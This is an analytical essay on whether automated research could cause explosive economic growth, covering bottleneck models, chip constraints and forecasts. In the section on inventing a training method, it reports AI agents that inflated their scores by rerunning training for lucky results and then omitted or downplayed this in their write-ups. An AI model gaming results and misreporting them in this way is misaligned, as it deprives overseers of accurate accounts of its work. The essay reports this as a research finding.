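The share of tasks that AI can do varies between fields even more than σ does. In pure mathematics, AI could do nearly all of them, so even strong bottlenecks would allow an enormous acceleration. In particle physics, much of the work is building and running detectors.

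A field that speeds up may also be held back by fields that don't. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". A much better solar cell is worth less if nobody improves batteries or power lines. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, in *Bottlenecks, Sectoral Imbalances, and the US Productivity Slowdown*, propose that something similar helps explain disappointing American growth since the 1970s. Computing and electronics improved quickly, but how well an industry innovates also depends on what its other suppliers invent.

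### Do bottlenecks weaken over time?

Benjamin Jones treats σ as a constant, as do Jones and Tonetti, but it may well be higher over a decade than over a week. A biologist who gets unlimited analysis on Monday still has the same experiments booked for Tuesday. Given a few years, she can redesign her research to make use of the extra analysis, perhaps by replacing hundreds of crude tests with ten informative ones.

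This would raise the ceiling a lot. With half of all tasks automated, the ceiling is 4 times at a σ of 0.5 and 16 times at 0.75, and there is no ceiling at 1 or above. Clancy accepts that his result would fail if researchers could make as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and much more data analysis. But he thinks the tasks only people can do are important bottlenecks in a large part of innovation.

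Researchers also have good reason to work on the bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this incentive. In the model, new ideas improve machines by the same proportion at every task, so nobody can aim research at a bottleneck. Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate kind of labour, whose number could grow much faster than the human population.

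These criticisms are fair, and they suggest that the slower simulation is too slow. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee a solution. Drug companies have stood to gain billions of dollars from shorter clinical trials for decades, and trials still take years.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) goes further and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger expects robots to match typical human workers around the end of this decade, and argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are no longer human labour. This would be right if everything else could expand quickly, but some of the slowest steps in research involve little labour. Replacing nurses with robots wouldn't make a patient's disease progress any faster, for example, so σ would still determine how much other work could make up for the wait.

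How quickly machines take over tasks may matter as much as σ. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

### Can AI change which tasks research needs?

Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed. They treat a new method as a better way to do an old task, so tilling the soil remains one task whether a farmer uses a spade, an ox or a tractor. But some inventions remove tasks. When AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure well enough, a biologist doesn't need to grow a crystal of the protein, which is better than having a robot that grows crystals quickly.

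Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (*From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, 2026) argue that AI has caused less disruption than people expected mainly because most organisations use it to speed up workflows designed before it existed. They distinguish this from "reconstruction", the stage they place after augmentation and automation. Estimates based on today's list of tasks could therefore be too low, especially in fields where habit rather than biology sets the order of work.

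New tools also create new tasks. Computers took over huge calculations in particle physics, but people's share of the important tasks stayed high, according to a discussion by the economist Bronwyn Hall that Benjamin Jones cites. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, Jones argues that automation always creates bottlenecks that only people can solve. "Always" is hard to justify from history, because no earlier machine could learn new tasks as readily as current AI does. Still, AI has clearly created some new work, since scientists now spend hours checking its output.

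A small change to the list of tasks can matter more than a large gain in speed. Suppose a project has ten consecutive tasks that each take a month, and AI does nine of them instantly. The project now takes one month instead of ten. If AI's results need an extra month of checking, the project takes two months, and the speedup falls from tenfold to fivefold. If AI instead makes the last human task unnecessary, the project takes almost no time.

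This also complicates attempts to measure γ. Benjamin Jones suggests using benchmarks such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. When he wrote in 2025, the best AI could do 21% of the replication work. This score helps track how much of the existing process machines can do, but a system that reached the same findings by a shorter route might skip hundreds of the listed tasks and get a low mark.

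## When AI research improves AI

AI research can produce systems that are better at research, and most of its experiments run on computers. A biologist has to grow cells to test a new idea, but a machine-learning researcher can test a new training method by writing code, training a model and checking its scores. With enough computer chips, machines could in principle do all of this work without handling anything physical.

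AI research can also improve the AI that does it. An AI model suggests a change to how developers train models, then writes the code to test it. If the change works, the next model is cheaper to train or more capable, and it can look for further changes. This has already happened on a small scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025) mention in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%.

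AI training was becoming more efficient long before AI helped much with the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better methods cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues don't think it is certain, because better ideas may get harder to find, or something other than intelligence may run short.

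Computing power is the most likely shortage. AI companies need chips to train new models, run existing ones, and do experiments. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for experiments, and testing a new training method takes 1,000 of them for a week. It can test ten methods a week, whether the ideas come from ten people or a million copies of an AI model.

### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

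Most growth models treat technology as a single quantity. Davidson and colleagues instead use separate equations for idea production in software, chips and the rest of the economy. Their values for β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, are about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the rest of the economy.

Progress in each of these areas increases the supply of AI researchers. Better software lets each chip do more research, better chips do more calculations per dollar, and a richer economy can buy more chips. Growth is explosive if this feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

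A simplified version of the model reproduces their results. It assumes that doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1), and that the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is also 1. If machines do a share f of the research tasks in a field, a 1% increase in the supply of AI labour raises research effort there by f%, which eventually improves the field's technology by f/β%. If the combined improvements across all fields raise the supply of AI labour by more than another 1%, each round of growth is bigger than the last.

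| Where machines do a share f of the work | Condition for explosive growth | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f/1 > 1 | 100% |
| Chip research only | f/0.2 > 1 | 20% |
| Software and chip research | f/1 + f/0.2 = 6f > 1 | 17% |
| Everywhere | 6f + 1.5f = 7.5f > 1 | 13% |

In the last row, the rest of the economy adds about 1.5f. Of this, f comes from machines doing a share f of ordinary production, because the extra output pays for extra chips. The remaining 0.5f, roughly, comes from research in other industries, which adds less because its β is so high.

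Davidson and colleagues also simulate a future in which machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The equations reach infinity within six years. The simplified condition helps explain why 5% is enough. Automating all software research brings the total to exactly 1, where technology grows at a steady rate, and automating 5% of the work in other sectors raises it to about 1.3.

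In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth stays below 3% for most of the century if past trends continue. These simulations use different assumptions, including a β of 3 for the whole economy. If software and chips also had a β of 3.1 in the simplified model, automating all research on both would bring the total to only 0.65, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 47%.

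With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, no fixed share of automation below 100% would be enough, so machines would have to keep taking over new tasks quickly. Jones and Tonetti assume this will happen at about the historical rate, while Davidson and colleagues consider what happens if AI research is automated far faster.

Separate values of β make sense because Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find at very different speeds in different industries. But the result depends heavily on the value for chips. If that value rose from 0.2 to 1 as transistors approached the size of atoms, the threshold for software and chip research would rise from 17% to 50%. The 0.2 estimate also comes from decades in which chip researchers had more and more equipment to test their designs, so AI researchers might make slower progress without new test plants.

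### How long each round takes

A better chip design is useful only after a plant has made the chips, and a better training method only after someone has trained a model with it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time" and shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero.

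Growth could still be extraordinary if each generation of AI took a fixed time to develop. If each took three months and the first four improved AI by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, AI would be 1,024 times better after a year. If the factors kept doubling, this growth would eventually overtake any exponential, although AI's level would be finite on every date. The difference between this and a true mathematical explosion might not matter much to people living through it.

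Ord expects any period of accelerating growth to end, or at least change character, once developers can't shorten the generation time further. The six-year simulation is therefore more useful as a warning that growth could become very fast than as a guide to when it would peak. Each cycle of improvement could be much shorter for software than for chips, but even a software improvement usually needs a training run.

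### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

An AI company could have millions of AI researchers long before it had enough chips to test all their ideas. Whether the chip shortage would stop an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If it is above 1, more or better researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully. Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as AI improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

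One study tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes.

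The first calculation uses the total amount of computing and gives an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for an explosion. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

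The answers conflict because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of computing falls by a factor of ten but training a leading model takes 100 times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before. The companies' growing spending on computing looks like a switch to a cheaper input in the first calculation, but in the second it looks as if they had to keep buying an input even as its price rose.

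The data are too weak to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the company's training computing, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption is especially a problem for the second calculation, because it keeps the number of possible full-scale experiments constant and puts training computing on both sides of the equation. That leaves little for prices to explain, so an elasticity near zero isn't surprising.

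A better test would measure how well small experiments predict results at full scale. If a model one-thousandth the size gives the same answer, a company can test 1,000 methods with the computing power needed to test one at full scale. People already rely on small experiments, so using them doesn't by itself make progress accelerate. But if AI kept getting better at learning from them, the same number of chips could be used to test more methods each year.

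### More copies and more capable models

Most models of self-improving AI also treat many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The usual equations imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Ord similarly objects that models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers keeps growing but none of them become smarter.

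Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing. In the model, the supply of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed, and σ between tasks is 0.61.

The table shows research output under these assumptions, compared with people working without AI. "AI labour" is how much work AI could do with the available chips, relative to the work done by the company's human researchers.

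| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human labour | 4.3 times | 11 times | 11 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 times | 207 times | 959 times |
| Unlimited | 5.9 times | 366 times | About 134,000 times |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making it 100 times more efficient raises output from 4.3 to 5.8 times the baseline. If AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90% to 99% does not increase output, because the same computing power has to cover more work.

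An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli's conditions are

Efficiency return = λη/β > 1

Capability return = λμ/[(1−σ)β] > 1

A 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η (eta) percent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. If the efficiency return is above 1, doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the supply of AI labour. If the capability return is above 1, the same doubling of research also more than doubles the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks.

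Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return from studies of how quickly the computing AI needs for a given task falls. For capability, he combines the length of tasks AI can complete in METR's tests with data on how long research tasks take people. His best estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions hold, though the one for efficiency only barely does.

But plausible values range from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When he drew random values for the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. It never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so better measurements would be very valuable.

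The model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing they need for experiments, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. If Whitfill and Wu's second calculation is right, the need to run experiments could prevent an explosion even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. The capability estimate may also be too high, because it relies on METR tasks that mostly have clear answers, and AI seems to be worse at the parts of research that require judgement.

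### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues make a simpler estimate, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They calculate that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore too weak to sustain itself for now, though there is evidence that it has been getting stronger.

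The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

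Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A doubled pace is a large effect, but it doesn't establish that progress could keep accelerating by itself. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't explain the acceleration. But the supply of computing was still growing, whereas Tadepalli, like Cunningham and colleagues, asks what would happen if that growth stopped. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that finding properly because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating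 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that tested whether AI can do the research itself. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would match one that people had recently published, which neither model had seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI agent started with a strong existing method and had 3,000 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, but no internet access.

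On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to improve on the existing method.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

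The models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, but neither fully matched its result. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without saying where it came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

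### Fixing well-measured faults

AI did much better in an experiment on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, making up facts and agreeing with users who are wrong.

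Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours:

1. They read a shared survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of what the agents had already tried.
2. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU.
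5. A separate program scored the model on several tests, and the agents used the scores to choose their next methods.

A method's score was the geometric mean of its gains, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so it was hard to do well by improving on only one test. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none on a third would get zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

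The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven. On average, the agents overtook the human ideas after 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

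The comparison gave the agents an advantage. The researchers could not revise the idea they submitted, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best of many attempts favours lucky scores. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. People might have done much better with a few rounds of feedback. Chen and colleagues accept this and suggest that people design the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

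### Why the results differ

Both experiments had numerical scores, so the lack of a clear measure of success can't explain the difference. A lack of computing power can't explain it either, because the less successful agents had more. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time, while training for 150 half-hour attempts at reducing a fault takes about 75 hours.

The tasks differed partly in how far they were from existing work. Small language models had many known faults, and the literature contained many methods that agents could adapt and combine. Epoch's agents had to improve on a strong method and match the gains from a successful published paper, which is a much higher standard than an idea that nobody had been able to test and revise.

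How the research was organised probably mattered too. Chen and colleagues' agents got a quick, independent score for each attempt and could build on one another's code. Some resubmitted unchanged methods to try for a lucky score, just as Epoch's agents reran their training. But Chen and colleagues monitored all 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Similar checks might have made Epoch's agents more honest, but wouldn't have given them a better idea.

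The experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't show which of these explanations matters most. A more informative experiment would give the same agents increasingly original goals while keeping the scoring and computing budget the same.

The effects of this feedback loop depend on whether AI gets better at research generally or only at raising particular scores. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, and broader ones that make AI useful elsewhere. AI could become very good at making training cheaper without becoming much better at choosing a biology experiment. AI research could then speed up a great deal while other sciences gained far less.

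## Whether automated research or automated production matters more

AI could raise economic growth by speeding up research or by automating ordinary work, such as driving lorries or assembling more machines. Trammell and Korinek compare the two using the same growth equations and find that automating production has the more predictable effect.

### Machines that build machines

If machines can replace workers in every job, the economy's output in the simplest case is

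Output = A × machines + B × workers

A is what one machine produces in a year, measured in new machines, and B is what one worker produces. Suppose A is 0.5, so each machine produces the equivalent of half a new machine a year, and the economy invests 40% of its output. If we ignore workers' output, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year, or 15% if one machine in 20 wears out each year. This growth can continue without new inventions. In today's economy, each extra machine adds less than the one before because there are too few people to work with it.

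If technology improves as well, A rises and growth keeps speeding up. Scarce natural resources would weaken this effect but still leave growth very fast. If machines did all the work and natural resources' share of income stayed at 5%, a 1% annual improvement in technology would support 20% annual growth, compared with 1.5% when machines do a third of the work. Growth would eventually be much slower if some resource proved essential and people couldn't learn to use it more efficiently.

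Robots wouldn't have to get better for this to happen eventually. A robot that costs $500,000 a year to own and run can't compete with a worker paid $50,000. But if wages rose by 2% a year and the robot's cost stayed the same, the robot would be cheaper than the worker after about 116 years.

One of the two economists examined the supply chains for robots and computers up to 2025 and found little evidence that such growth had begun.

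### Research without robots

If only research is automated, growth could become explosive, fade after an initial jump, or barely change in the long run, depending on how quickly ideas get harder for machines to find and whether research has a maximum speed.

Trammell and Korinek add that research may depend on information that comes only from economic activity. Companies learn by making and selling things, so millions of virtual researchers could have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce the information they need.

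Automating production would also increase the effect of automated research on growth. With β at 3 and λ at 1, fully automating research wouldn't be enough for explosive growth if machines did only a third of production. If machines did all production and natural resources accounted for 5% of income, automating about 15% of research would be enough. The largest effect of automated research might therefore be to speed up the development of robots that automate everything else.

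Workers would probably keep a substantial share of income if only research were automated. If production were automated too, nearly all the extra income would go to the machines' owners, and wages could rise or fall.

### The case for ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work, even after machines can do research. Their evidence is that they can trace only a small share of past growth to research. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of that. Private research contributed 0.2 points according to official figures, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about as much. Together, they explain about half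 of TFP growth but only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour.

About half of the growth in output per hour came from extra capital, such as machinery. Other sources included better management and learning through practice. American spending is also weighted toward capital, with about $5 trillion a year going to capital investment and $1 trillion to private research.

This accounting probably understates research's contribution to the growth, because better technology makes more machinery worth buying. If machines do a third of the work, counting the extra machinery raises research's share from a fifth to nearly a third.

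Erdil and Barnett's figures also suggest that a limited number of AI workers would be more useful in research than in other work. They estimate that a 1% increase in all labour raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in research. But the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. An extra dollar spent on research labour would therefore raise output about four times as much as an extra dollar spent on labour in general, if paying for more researchers works as well as other research spending.

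So few people work in research that AI could multiply their number quickly. The 10 million virtual researchers in Trammell and Korinek's estimate would double the world's research workforce. The same number of AI workers would add only about 0.3% to the total workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. But companies decide where to use AI based on what they can earn, and Erdil and Barnett point out that much of the benefit of research goes to others.

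They also expect ordinary jobs to be easier to automate. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. An AI able to do all of that could probably already do many other jobs.

These were the two researchers' own guesses about the tasks. Laboratory work seems to support them, but mathematics does not, because AI settled hundreds of open problems before it had any large effect on total employment.

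### Why research might come first

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies may automate AI research before most other office work. If early AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them to replace very highly paid people, such as AI researchers. Research can also tolerate many failed attempts, and few regulations require a person to do it. AI companies know this work well and have detailed records of it to train on.

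The reply accepts that broad automation might add more to GDP. But a country that automated weapons research or chip design could gain more power than one that automated shops and offices. A reader comments that a cure for cancer would be worth more to people than what it adds to GDP.

These are good reasons to expect AI research to be automated early, but they don't show that automating it could transform the economy on its own. Erdil and Barnett think AI research will run short of computing power for experiments. They calculate that if researchers and experiments were only as interchangeable as labour and capital in American manufacturing, where one estimate of σ is 0.7, an explosion based on software alone would fade before software became ten times as efficient.

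### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ partly because some leave out its effect on research. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who left it out, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55% and GDP by at most 0.90% in total over ten years.

His method multiplies the share of work that AI can profitably take over by the saving on that work. Suppose AI can profitably do 5% of the economy's work and cuts the labour cost of that work by 25%, and labour makes up 57% of the total cost. Productivity then rises by 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.57, or about 0.7%.

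Acemoglu's estimate leaves out changes to science because, in a passage Agrawal and colleagues quote, he says large advances of that kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". It therefore assumes that automated science won't matter much by the mid-2030s, and can't be used as evidence for that view.

The same method can give a much higher estimate even without counting any gains from science. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the savings using experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by 8%. It also assumes that automation is profitable wherever AI can do the work. The result is a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, more than 30 times Acemoglu's upper limit for TFP.

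### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, concentrate on the research that Acemoglu leaves out. They think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within ten years, starting soon after it can do as much research as all human researchers combined. Their main calculation uses the idea production function with these inputs:

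- λ is 0.75, so doubling research effort makes progress about 68% faster.
- β is 2.4, so ideas get harder to find fairly quickly.
- Human research effort grows by 4% a year, which supports technological progress of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.
- AI research effort grows fivefold every year for ten years, or about 10 million-fold in total.

At 1.25% a year, technology becomes about 3.5 times as good in a century. To find out how much it improves in the accelerated decade, the equation can be rearranged as

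A^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 × (S^0.75 added up over the decade)

A is the level of technology and S is research effort, both relative to their starting levels. The 0.03 is β multiplied by the usual growth rate. If S grows fivefold each year, the sum is about 145,000 and the right-hand side is about 4,340, so A is about 33, or 280 years of progress at the usual rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse get a 50-fold improvement and more than 300 years, but the difference doesn't affect their conclusion.

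The growth of AI research effort matters most in this version. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it already grows about 25-fold a year, because models become ten times as efficient and the computing power to run them rises 2.5-fold. They assume fivefold growth, which allows for a considerable slowdown. To fit a century of progress into ten years, research effort must rise about 2,700-fold if it grows at a constant rate, or less if much of the increase comes early.

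The calculation so far treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which research needs physical inputs, such as equipment and laboratory labour, and thinking accounts for 70% of the effort. In another version, experiments must be run one after another, so each extra researcher adds less than the last. The table gives the solutions to the equation for these cases and for one where physical inputs are essential.

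| Assumption | Years of normal progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 280 |
| AI research effort has half as many doublings | 103 |
| Physical inputs stay fixed, σ = 1 | 170 |
| Experiments have to follow one another | 38 |
| Physical inputs stay fixed, σ = 0.5 | 18 |
| Physical inputs double every 2.5 years, σ = 0.5 | 41 |

When σ is 0.5 and physical inputs stay fixed, effective research effort cannot exceed 3.3 times its starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for bottlenecks by assuming that a century of progress needs ten times as much thinking, but more thinking cannot overcome a bottleneck if it has stopped adding to research effort.

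They also acknowledge that the case for a tenfold acceleration "no longer seems clear" if experiments must run one after another and ideas get harder to find. The table's figure of 38 years includes both effects.

Their main reply is that fields such as mathematics and computational biology could advance enough to make up for slower ones. AI could also reanalyse old data and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the best experiments. Better planning would make experiments less of a bottleneck. The argument that fast fields could make up for slower ones is less convincing, because the usefulness of a fast field's results can depend on progress in slower fields.

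Society could also build more laboratories. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves and spend three-quarters of their capacity doing so, so the number of factories doubles about every 2.5 years. If physical research inputs grew at that rate and σ were 0.5, the decade would bring 41 years of progress. For the decade to bring a full century of progress, these inputs would have to grow more than 600-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

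MacAskill and Moorhouse think industry might grow that fast. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 could do work worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in under six months. But no robot can yet replace a typical manual worker so completely, and its earnings would fall as more robots competed for the same work. So if experiments are essential, a century of progress in a decade depends on automated production as well as automated research.

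### Current forecasts

Survey forecasts are more cautious. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 1.7% to 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect.

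Economists in the survey also considered a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. They still predicted growth of only 3.5% in that scenario. They gave it a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

That forecast is surprisingly low if machines take over both research and production. But the scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents could assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay its use.

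The table also includes two estimates that Karger and colleagues summarise, one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel and one by Filippucci, Gal and Schief.

| Author | Date | What machines take over | Assumed bottleneck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Some ordinary tasks | Few tasks are worth automating | TFP at most 0.55% higher after ten years |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 2024 | Tasks in sectors suited to AI | Sectors where AI does little | TFP growth 0.25 to 0.6 points higher a year |
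| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Tasks within reach of GPT-4 and added software | Adoption and cost | TFP growth 0.5 to 1.3 points higher a year |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 2025 | Tasks suited to language models | Fixed set of tasks, no faster research | Productivity about 20% higher after ten years |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2026 | Most tasks, in the rapid scenario | Slow adoption | GDP growth of 3.5% a year |
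| Jones and Tonetti | 2026 | Production and research, at the historical pace | Tasks that still need people | Growth in income per person reaches 3% late this century |
| Amodei | 2024 | Research in biology | Slow experiments | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2025 | Research | Harder ideas and duplicated work | A century of progress in ten years |
| Davidson and colleagues | 2026 | All software research and 5% of other work | Harder ideas | Equations reach infinity within six years |

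Some predictions are even higher. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

The results don't all measure the same thing. A century's worth of technological progress would not necessarily produce a century's worth of GDP growth, because industries that improve quickly often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, became far more productive during the twentieth century and now accounts for less than 1% of American GDP.

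### What the forecasting record can tell us

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

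Todd's own forecasts were also too low. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054.

Some forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median prediction was 20 percentage points too low.

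The forecasting record is a good reason to distrust low forecasts of AI's capabilities, but a much weaker reason to expect fast economic growth. Most forecasters also predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, sooner than superforecasters expected, but that is only about 0.3% of American GDP.

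A person can also expect extremely capable AI without expecting fast growth. Yudkowsky's main prediction is that growth stays at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run disagreements came mainly from different views about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from when they expected it to arrive. Correctly predicting the mathematics results of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict how fast companies will build robots or whether experiments will hold back research. AI has not yet caused a large acceleration in economic growth, so no forecaster has a record of predicting one.
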